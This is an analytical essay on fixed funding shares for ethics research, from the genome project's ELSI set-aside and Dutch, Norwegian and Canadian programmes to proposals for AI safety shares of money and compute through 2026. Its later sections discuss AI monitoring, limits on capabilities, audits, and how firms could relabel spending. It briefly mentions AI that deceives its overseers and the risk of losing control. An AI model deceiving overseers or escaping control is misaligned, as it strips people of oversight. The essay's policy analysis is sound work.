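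The steering body became the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, which invested €560 million over more than a decade. It spent 5 percent of its budget on ELSA work, according to *Harvesting Results* (2013), a final report by the director of the CSG Centre for Society and the Life Sciences, which received much of the money. That would be €28 million. But the centre had €8 million for its first phase, from 2004 to 2008, according to a presentation by Nelis in *Genomics & Society*, and Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*, give a budget of €25 million for the larger programme that followed. If those sums do not overlap, they total €33 million, even without the separate grants that the national research council awarded to individual researchers. The 5 percent figure was therefore probably a rough description of the spending.

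### A centre close to the laboratories

Dutch social scientists and genomics experts wanted to build a network from the bottom up, in which social scientists could bring their own views to the biologists. Huijer (2006), in *Between Dreams and Reality*, reports that this hope failed in the last stage of founding the network. The research agenda then mainly served the aim of introducing genomics into society properly. The funder invited experts to bid for a national centre and in December 2002 chose Radboud University in Nijmegen, with the philosopher Hub Zwart as director.

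The centre's stated mission was to analyse, assess and improve the conditions for the "societal embedding of genomics". This supports Huijer's complaint, because it presupposes that genomics should be embedded. Almost every project involved contact with a genomics research centre, and some of the social researchers had desks in or near the laboratories.

Still, some of the work was critical rather than promotional. One project on government efforts to find alternatives to animal experiments concluded that funders had widened the meaning of "alternatives" and concentrated on technical solutions, so the number of experiments did not fall significantly. Another studied the Dutch genomics system's own drive to create economic value. A third found that experts who speak with authority about what is technically feasible can discourage the public from discussing whether it is morally desirable.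 These accounts come from the centre's own summaries, which do not report whether any funder changed course.

Zwart and colleagues defend working this closely with scientists, arguing that critics become more precise when they show scientists a draft and listen to their objections. This holds for factual mistakes, but it is less convincing when the disagreement is about whether the research should happen, because the scientists then have a stake in the answer. Zwart concedes in the final report for the centre that the tension between "going native" and voicing criticism is "there to stay".

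By 2013 the centre had run more than 70 research projects. Like the American programme in its early years, it also funded teaching. Its six mobile DNA laboratories, developed with the genomics centres, had reached more than 100,000 school students. In 2011 a committee reviewing the whole genomics initiative called the centre's approach "a best practice for other research programmes".

Despite the praise, no new guaranteed share replaced the Dutch one when the centre's second programme ended in 2013. The share was part of a temporary investment programme that the cabinet had to renew. The cabinet had renewed it once, with €271 million for a second term in which the genomics centres were to focus more on turning research into economic value, according to Bionity's *Dutch Cabinet awards NGI EUR 271 million*. By 2013, the research council had started a programme for "responsible innovation",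 which required partnerships with private companies and was meant to strengthen leading Dutch industries. Zwart and colleagues complain that the programme's latest call for proposals listed in advance the eligible topics and the issues researchers had to address under each.

Zwart was hardly neutral, since he had lost a large budget, but a list of permitted questions is a real restriction. Some of what the share had funded survived. Six of the centre's researchers had become professors, and its network won places in four new European projects. The name also survives in the Dutch "ELSA labs". A recent article on AI, *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, came out of these labs.

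### Norway's percentages and Canada's condition

Norway began with a separate programme, through which its research council funded ELSA work on biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology from 2002. The programme focused first on genomics and later on nanotechnology and new materials. In December 2012, as the programme neared its end, Norwegian researchers met in Oslo to discuss how their field could continue. Forsberg (2014) argues in *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?* that without a dedicated programme, their network would need to win legitimacy to last.

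According to Dolan and colleagues, two science programmes, BIOTEK2021 in biotechnology and NANO2021 in nanotechnology, each allocated between 2 and 5 percent of their funding to ELSA. This kept money in the field, but a range is a much weaker commitment than a floor. A programme with 100 million kroner could give social research 2 million or 5 million and still be within the range. The change also moved researchers from a budget of their own to small parts of budgets designed for scientists.

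*We have never been ELSI researchers*, a 2014 article by Norwegian scholars, warns that focusing exclusively on collaboration with scientists can hide questions of power. It recommends keeping the collaboration and adding "independent, external scrutiny".

Canada made ethics research a condition of funding instead of reserving a percentage of the budget for it. Genome Canada, a non-profit corporation that receives federal money, has had a programme called GE³LS since 2000, which covers economic and environmental questions as well as ethical, legal and social ones. Each of Genome Canada's large applied research projects must include GE³LS research and name a person to lead it, according to *The expanding global genomics landscape* (Howley, Haas and colleagues, 2025). The writers include staff of Genome Canada and other national programmes, so they are reliable on the rules but not impartial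 about the results.

A Canadian team cannot get one of these large grants without an ethics researcher, whereas the American law lets a genome project go ahead without one. But a team could satisfy a rule like Canada's with a small, uncontroversial study, and the social researcher needs the geneticists' cooperation to get the grant. Genome Canada has also funded independent GE³LS projects, so social researchers can get funding without joining a genomics team.

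### Paying for the work without a percentage

The European Union introduced the ELSA label in its main research funding programme in 1994. In the programme that ran to 2020, the European Commission replaced the label with "responsible research and innovation". René von Schomberg, a Commission official who promoted the new term, said in 2012 that it treated ethics "as a stimulus, not as an obstacle". Researchers would ask what good a technology should achieve, and would follow it from the laboratory to production and distribution.

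Zwart and colleagues call von Schomberg's picture of the older research a caricature, since ELSA researchers had already tried to get involved early and had not just looked for harms. They see the emphasis on jobs, competitiveness and industrial partners as the main novelty. They point out that funders invented both labels and left researchers to work out what the labels meant. In his final report for the Dutch centre, Zwart compared the field to Elsa in Wagner's opera *Lohengrin*, who must not ask her husband's name, and wondered which questions researchers would no longer be allowed to ask.

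A fixed percentage would not have prevented this, because the Commission could have kept the share and changed what it paid for. The American law offers more protection because it names ethical and legal issues as the subject of the spending.

Britain funded social research on genomics separately from the science. From 2002 to 2012 its Economic and Social Research Council paid for a network of centres to do this research, so the geneticists' funder did not control the social scientists' grants. This is the clearest alternative to the American arrangement, but the money was not permanent, and the network lasted about as long as the Dutch share.

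In Japan, government science plans have mentioned ELSI since 2006, and some projects in a large national research programme require applicants to include it in their research design. Yet *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation* (Matsuo, Hagino and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's efforts as "largely sporadic" and attributes this to a lack of agreement about what the work involves. Some people take it to mean preventing research misconduct, while in agriculture it tends to mean getting the public to accept a product. More money would not resolve that confusion, and setting a percentage might hide it, because a funder could count any of these activities toward the total.

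In 2003 the US Congress passed a nanotechnology law that called for research on the technology's effects on society, combined with the science where possible, but set no percentage for it. In 2005 Erik Fisher published an article on the lessons of the genome project's ELSI Program for this kind of research. In 2025 Wellcome, a British research charity, announced £10 million for a project to develop the tools for building human chromosomes from scratch. The project includes a social science programme, based at the University of Kent, that runs alongside the laboratory work.

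### Durability and independence

The lifespan of the parent programme explains the lifespan of the ethics funding better than the percentage does. The Dutch lost their share when a temporary programme ended, and the US Department of Energy likewise closed its ethics programme after the first genome sequence. Canada has kept its programme for 25 years without a fixed share. A better test of the percentage itself would be a permanent science agency that voluntarily promised a percentage and later came under pressure to cut it, but none of these programmes clearly fits that description.

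Setting aside a percentage also did little to make ethics research independent of genomics funders. In both the United States and the Netherlands, the body that funded the genomics also controlled the ethics money, and researchers complained that the agenda leaned toward getting genomics accepted. Britain's separate funder should have reduced that pressure, but it is unclear whether the British centres were more critical or more influential than the Dutch one. A fair comparison would have to look at researchers' unfunded proposals as well as their published work.

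### Five percent for geoengineering

In *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, Dreiman and Green (2025) propose requiring geoengineering research to spend 5 percent of its total budget on independent ELSI research. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere.

Dreiman and Green start from the objection that geoengineers would be "playing God". People, unlike God, are not all-powerful, all-knowing or perfectly good, so they want rules that improve human control, knowledge and benevolence. They think existing proposals neglect benevolence, and the ethics share is one of their four remedies. They model it on the genome project, but wrongly say that the project's ethics research was guaranteed 5 percent of the whole budget.

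The geoengineering proposal tries to correct the model's main weakness by requiring the new research to be independent. It cites Philip Kitcher, who argued that the American programme could not be truly independent inside the genome project. It also sets the share as a percentage of the total budget, which leaves a funder less room to shrink it. Besides the share, the proposal would require anyone planning to use geoengineering to state its benevolent purpose and commit to compensating people it harmed. The authorities would need clear powers to act if a project departed from that purpose.

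But Dreiman and Green do not say how to secure the independence, including who would hold the money, who would choose the reviewers, and what would protect a researcher who concluded that a programme should stop. They expect the research to improve geoengineering and make it more legitimate to the public, which gives a funder a reason to prefer reassuring studies. They also suggest using some of the money to speed up public debate, so that a decision might take two to four years instead of five to ten. A faster debate could still end in a refusal, but it would leave less time for the kind of slow study that the American programme funded on cystic fibrosis.

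It is also hard to decide what spending the 5 percent should apply to. Dreiman and Green acknowledge that the line between research and use is hazy, and cite scientists who think nobody can study the technique accurately without trying it at full scale. One plan they discuss would begin with 4,000 flights a year. If the 5 percent applied only to research, a government could pay for those flights from an operating budget without spending any more on ethics. If it applied to the flights as well, the ethics money would grow fastest after the decision to go ahead, when that decision would be hardest to reverse.

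## 2023 to 2026: the genome share as a model for AI safety spending

AI is a harder case than geoengineering because private companies already do most of the leading research and sell the results. Several writers have nevertheless offered the genome project's ethics programme as a model for AI, though few of them ask for a percentage. The people who ask for an AI safety share, meaning a fixed part of a developer's or funder's money, computing power or staff, rarely mention the genome project and mostly want technical research on keeping AI systems under control. A share could therefore fund the work one group wants without funding any of the work the other wants.

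### Nelson's "ELSI for AI"

The best-known recent comparison comes from Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who has written on genetics and led the drafting of a set of AI principles at the White House science office. Her *Science* article, *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025), began with harms reported that summer. The parents of a 16-year-old had sued OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot, ChatGPT, contributed to their son's suicide. A man had been hospitalized after following ChatGPT's advice to add sodium bromide to his diet. Another had reportedly spent more than two days in jail because facial recognition software misidentified him. Nelson acknowledged that nobody had comprehensive figures on how often AI fails.

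Her proposal does not appear to ask for a percentage. The language scholar Brigitte Nerlich summarised it in a blog post, Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025), as four principles: ethics research integrated with the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. The summary doesn't give an amount for the funding or name anyone who would have to pay it.

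Nelson is not pressing for a law either. Discussing how companies might come to involve the public earlier, in the podcast interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she said that governance and regulation were necessary. But she was "not saying like pass a law and make them", partly because she did not expect the United States to pass one. She appealed to companies' interest in their reputations and in winning customers who distrust AI. Her version of ELSI therefore leaves out both the fixed share of spending and the legal guarantee, which did most to keep the American genome programme going.

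She told her interviewer that ELSI for AI was a way of thinking ahead about social uses and harms, and "not for an answer". Her example was the Chinese researcher who edited the genes of human embryos. Years of ethical discussion had not stopped him, she said, but had let scientists around the world agree almost at once that he had done wrong. By contrast, when a young person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, people still argue over whether the chatbot, the company or anyone else is responsible.

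The gene-editing case supports only a modest claim for ELSI grants, which paid for some of the early thinking about inherited genetic changes. Governments, scientific academies and religious bodies had also discussed the subject for decades, and many would probably have condemned the experiment even without the grants. The two cases also differ in commercial incentives, which have little to do with earlier research. A company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to dispute what caused a death, while scientists had no commercial reason to defend an isolated colleague.

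Nerlich welcomed the proposal but thought AI would be harder for outsiders to influence. People can picture a gene as part of a code and gene editing as snipping, but the important choices in an AI system may concern what a mathematical procedure should optimise, which most public consultation does not address. She also pointed to private control of AI and the speed of its development. These are serious differences, because the genome ethics programme had trouble influencing even a public agency that worked to a 15-year plan.

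### Earlier comparisons

Other writers had used the precedent before Nelson, not always accurately. Allen's 2019 Politico article, *There's a reason we don't know much about AI*, called the genome programme a good precedent for government study of AI, but dated the five percent share to 1990, when it was three percent. Allen quoted the medical researcher Isaac Kohane, who called the programme "a symbol" that NIH took ethics seriously and a warning to other geneticists to police themselves. That would be a real benefit, but the programme could provide it just as well if nobody read the research.

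In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral (2024) took the whole genome project as a model, not just its ethics budget. Coral, who runs the technology programmes at the think tank New America, wanted Congress to fund an international effort that would build an open language model for public use and invest in ethical and legal safeguards. She proposed no percentage for AI. She described the genome share first as a requirement of five percent and later as "up to 5 percent", which would be a ceiling that an agency could obey by spending nothing.

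The oldest of these comparisons is in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which the AI policy researchers Miles Brundage and Joanna Bryson used the genome project as a warning. They wanted American research agencies to fund work on AI's ethics and safety, but wrote that the project's ELSI research was widely regarded as having affected neither policy nor the science. To avoid the same result, they wanted AI funders to build ethics and safety into technical projects. They described the ELSI programme's reputation accurately, but that reputation was too harsh, given the programme's influence on consent and donor recruitment. Embedding ethics work in technical projects also has limits, as the haemochromatosis study showed.

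### A third of the budget and a fifth of the computing power

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio and Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and 23 colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This was the most ambitious well-known request for an AI safety share. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

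The third would cover overseeing AI systems that are good at producing false but convincing answers, understanding their inner workings, testing them for dangerous abilities, defending against misuse, and reducing bias. Only a little of this resembles ELSI research. Bengio and colleagues did not expect money to be enough, and they also wanted governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and halt it if necessary. Developers would have to show that their plans were safe.

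No large developer or public funder appears to have adopted the one-third figure. The paper explains it only as an amount comparable to spending on AI capabilities. Neither this figure nor Watson's three percent came with an estimate of what the research would cost.

OpenAI made the most prominent pledge in July 2023. It set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised amount.

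Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety team's share of computing power would have shrunk, because the base was the computing power secured by a fixed date in 2023 and later purchases did not add to it. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and its safety team keeps a fifth of the original amount. The team has 20 percent of the total at the start, 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three. By comparison, the genome institute's choice of base reduced its ethics share by only about a quarter in recent years.

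### What developers disclosed in 2026

By 2026 some developers were publishing figures, though these were not commitments. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on leading developers to slow down together. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that developers track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power.

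Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company said such measurements could be used to reserve resources for safety, but did not promise to keep its own figure above any level. It expected its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down.

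The company's own estimate for one week is limited evidence, and it leaves out salaries, which may matter more for safety research than for training large models. The number is still useful because outsiders can ask for it again next year. It is far below the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues wanted, although their share was of money and covered more subjects.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had paused some of its training of advanced models and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required. The figure matches the one in the 2023 pledge but is unrelated to it. Monitoring is an ongoing part of using AI more safely, whereas the pledge was for research into methods that did not yet exist. A developer that counted both as safety could report a high share while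 doing very little research.

Outsiders can count publications instead, but the result depends on what each company chooses to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, used a language model to sort developers' research by title. It warned against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's entries came from an index of papers and the others' came from company websites, where a front-page blog post serves a different purpose from a paper.

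The most detailed proposals concern computing power. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed minimum shares for serving customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Developers would also face limits on the models they could use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. The minimum for customers matters because extra safety work has to take computing power from either serving customers or making models more capable.

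Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of that choice. If the safety work takes computing power from customers, more capable systems still arrive on the same dates. If it takes computing power from capabilities research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. Under one set of assumptions, taking computing power from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. In both cases, the total hazard over the period, *H*, falls by about 48 percent, where the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

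These figures follow from Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts. The question did not arise in this form for the genome set-aside, because although ethics grants displaced some genetics grants, nobody thought that slowing the sequencing by a few percent would make it safer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Congress could require the genome institute to spend a share of its budget on ethics because Congress supplied that budget. AI developers get their money from customers and investors, so to set a similar share, a government would have to regulate their private spending or attach conditions to public grants and contracts. The genome law is a close precedent only for attaching conditions. An agency that funds AI research at universities could already reserve five percent for ethics or safety, using wording much like the genome law's, but this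 would not affect how the largest companies spend their own money.

Public funders can also make ethics a condition of every grant without setting a percentage. *ESR* (2021) describes how Stanford University withheld money from a major AI funding programme until applicants had discussed their project's possible harm to society with a review panel. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Their answers may have been too favourable because they needed the panel's approval. Even so, the panel reached every project the programme funded, which the genome institute's ethics grants never did.

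Competition makes a voluntary share harder to sustain in a company than in an agency. A developer that diverts computing power from its best model may fall behind one that does not, whereas the genome institute lost no customers by funding ethics research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gave investors an unusually direct account of this pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, reports that the company would accept outside evaluators even if other developers did not, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also thought the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

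OpenAI's pledge resembles Watson's before Congress made his law, because each depended on a few people continuing to want it. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its pledge, and the people inside who cared most about it left.

Secrecy also makes safety spending hard to check. Anyone can look up the genome institute's appropriation and work out that its ethics grants receive less than five percent of it. A listed company has to publish its total spending on research, but not how much goes to safety. Computing power may be easier to check than money. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical objects that use large amounts of electricity, and software can log their activity. But a log showing that a thousand chips ran for a week may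 not show whether the work was for safety.

Outside inspectors can help, but the company they inspect may limit what they publish. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could still say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An auditor of a company's safety spending share would probably have to accept similar terms.

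Most ELSI money went to university researchers, who could publish without the genome institute's permission. Much AI safety work needs access to unreleased models, so often only company employees can do it. Their employer chooses their projects, controls their computing power and can keep their results private. They are more like the old Working Group, whose anthology the institute's director could block, than like the grantees. A developer could give part of its share to universities, but researchers there would be studying older models unless they had access to the newest ones.

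The most important difference is that the same AI research can make a system both safer and more profitable. The genome institute could not easily count sequencing as ethics research, because a survey of how families react to a genetic test does not speed up sequencing. But training an AI model to follow instructions reliably reduces some risks, and customers will also pay for it. A company would have done much of this work without any safety share, and some of it helps build the more powerful systems that worry safety researchers.

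Nelson objects to technical safety work for another reason. She calls it "thin alignment", because a chatbot can behave as its makers intended in tests and still harm someone who uses it as a therapist or companion. The social research she wants would be harder to confuse with product development, but it would do little to help control a system that deceives its overseers. The Human Genome Project's set-aside funded the study of social effects, so it is a better precedent for a share spent on social research than for one spent on technical safety work.

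Neither kind of share can delay a release. The genome programme could only advise, which was tolerable for most genetic research. Bengio and colleagues feared an irreversible loss of control over AI, and advice given after that would be of little use. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different arrangement. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each developer would adopt common limits on its models and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

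The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but points out that this one ignores the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer might therefore make its systems much more capable without reaching the limit. Still, unlike a percentage set aside for research, even a badly measured limit addresses whether to build the next model.

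### Five percent of an invented $10 billion

In this example with invented figures, an imaginary developer spends $10 billion a year on research: $4 billion on training new models, $5.8 billion on other research by its own staff, and $200 million on grants to outside researchers. It already spends $200 million of its in-house money on work that almost everyone would call safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. A new rule requires it to spend five percent on safety.

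| Base | Size of base | Five percent of it | Extra safety spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research | $10 billion | $500 million | $300 million |
| All research except training new models | $6 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
| Grants to outside researchers | $200 million | $10 million | None, if in-house work counts |

The largest requirement is 50 times the smallest. Outside grants make up most of the genome institute's budget, but a company that calculated its required share from its outside grants could meet the requirement by spending very little.

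Suppose the rule uses the widest base, and the developer needs another $300 million of safety spending. It already spends $250 million on training models to follow instructions and give fewer false answers, and $50 million on monitoring customer accounts for misuse. By reclassifying both as safety, it raises its reported share from two percent to five without starting any new projects, reassigning staff or adding computing time.

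The genome programme had some protection against this.

| Genome programme rule | Would it catch the $300 million? |
|---|---|
| At least five percent of a stated sum | No. The relabelled total is exactly five percent. |
| The money is for proposals that outside experts review | Mostly. Product teams would have to apply, and reviewers could turn down ordinary product work. |
| The subject must be an ethical or legal issue | Partly. Training a model to follow instructions would be hard to describe that way, but the law defines neither term. |
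| The agency's total budget is public | No. This exposes a narrow base, not a misleading label. |
| The director must tell Congress if there are too few good proposals | No. A developer that relabels enough work never has to report a shortage. |

The genome law does not require an outside audit, nor does it require the money to pay for anything new. The second omission did little harm in 1990, because the institute had no earlier ethics programme to relabel. AI developers already have safety teams, so a share for them would need a baseline, such as safety spending in the year before the rule, and a requirement to spend more than that.

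Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose stricter accounting, though they aim to limit capabilities work rather than reward safety. A company would log each computing job and count any work that made AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also made AI safer. The hypothetical developer's $250 million would again count as capabilities work. Monitoring for misuse has its own category, so safety research would again be two percent.

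This rule excludes relabelled spending, but it also denies companies credit for some of the best safety research, because that research produces better models too. A strict auditor might even count less than the original $200 million, if testing models had helped to improve them. A developer trying to reach five percent would therefore have a reason to avoid useful safety projects that could also improve its models.

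Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they classed as non-capabilities work. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If 60 percent of the hypothetical developer's "safety" work were relabelled product work, about 18 of the 30 descriptions should show it. If only 10 percent were relabelled, the chance that none of the 30 would show it is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 percent. At 5 percent, the chance rises to about 21 percent. The calculation assumes that the descriptions are honest and that readers can recognise product work.

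An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company could face legal liability for misreporting. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could get around the basic method, and they list misclassified work and computing power rented elsewhere among the main loopholes. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with more checks. In their example accounts for a company, research that does not advance capabilities takes only 4 percent of all computing power, or just under 6 percent of the research portion. If the 6 percent error applies to all computing power, it could be larger than the entire safety share, so the method would be better at detecting a large cut in capabilities research than at proving that a small safety budget had grown.

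### The best case for a share

Supporters of an AI safety share can point out that research fields take years to build. HapMap's planners could consult specialists whom the ELSI Program had already funded. A funder that waits for an emergency will find few trained people to hire. If AI capabilities are improving quickly, this argument is stronger for AI than it was for genetics, because funders have less time to train people after the danger becomes clear.

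Gan's model gives some support to acting early. Among the fixed shares he tested, committing to one before knowing how well safety research would work did only slightly worse than waiting to find out, except when the safety work also made AI more capable. Supporters therefore have good reason to decide what counts as safety before debating whether the share should be 5 or 30 percent.

A share can also outlast the people who believed in it. The ELSI grants continued after Watson resigned, whereas OpenAI's safety team did not last a year after the company promised it computing power. The grants probably survived more because the law required them than because they were set as a percentage. But a number makes such a law easier to write, and it makes a broken promise easier to notice. Journalists could hardly have asked what happened to OpenAI's 20 percent if the company had promised only to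 take safety seriously.

A fixed share also grows with its base, but in AI much of the money would arrive late. If a developer's research computing doubles annually for four years, a fixed share provides 7 percent of its four-year total in the first year and 53 percent in the last. Gan's model supports putting more in early, relative to what customers receive. A share that started high and then fell might do more good than a constant one, but would be harder to defend politically.

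### The best case against it

Critics can object that nobody has shown that five percent, a fifth or a third is the right share for AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to work out a figure from the size of the danger. He notes that American policymakers value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that would be $5,000 per person each year.

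The amount worth spending also depends on how much safety the money can buy. Jones's business school reported his estimate that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk (Stanford GSB, 2026). In some of his scenarios, the figure exceeded 20 percent. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he said, though he was confident that current spending was far too low. His calculation is a better basis for a target than Watson's round number, but a single developer cannot work out what to reserve from a twentyfold range. Safety researchers also could not quickly put $310 billion to good use.

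A low figure may even do harm by making a company look responsible. Thomas Murray had a similar worry about the genome programme, but an AI developer has more to gain from looking responsible than a public agency did. It can advertise its 5 percent to customers, regulators and worried employees while keeping the results private. Anthropic has published a safety share of 6 percent, which would already satisfy a 5 percent floor calculated on the same base. Copying the genome figure would therefore require no change from Anthropic, and the company might treat it as permission to do less.

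A guaranteed safety budget would not change who makes a company's main decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special share, and its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. Safety researchers with a guaranteed budget could publish evidence against that plan if the company let them, but they could not make the company abandon it. The genome programme's ethics grantees could not make the programme abandon its plans either.

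Supporters could reply that they want both a share and outside control, as Bengio and colleagues did. That is reasonable, but the two measures overlap. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer that reached a limit could not build a more capable model until it had improved its oversight of the existing ones. It would then have a commercial reason to pay for the safety research it needed, even without a fixed percentage. But each developer would be making the promise for itself, and the proposal as Kaplan describes it does not let an outsider decide whether the milestone has been reached.
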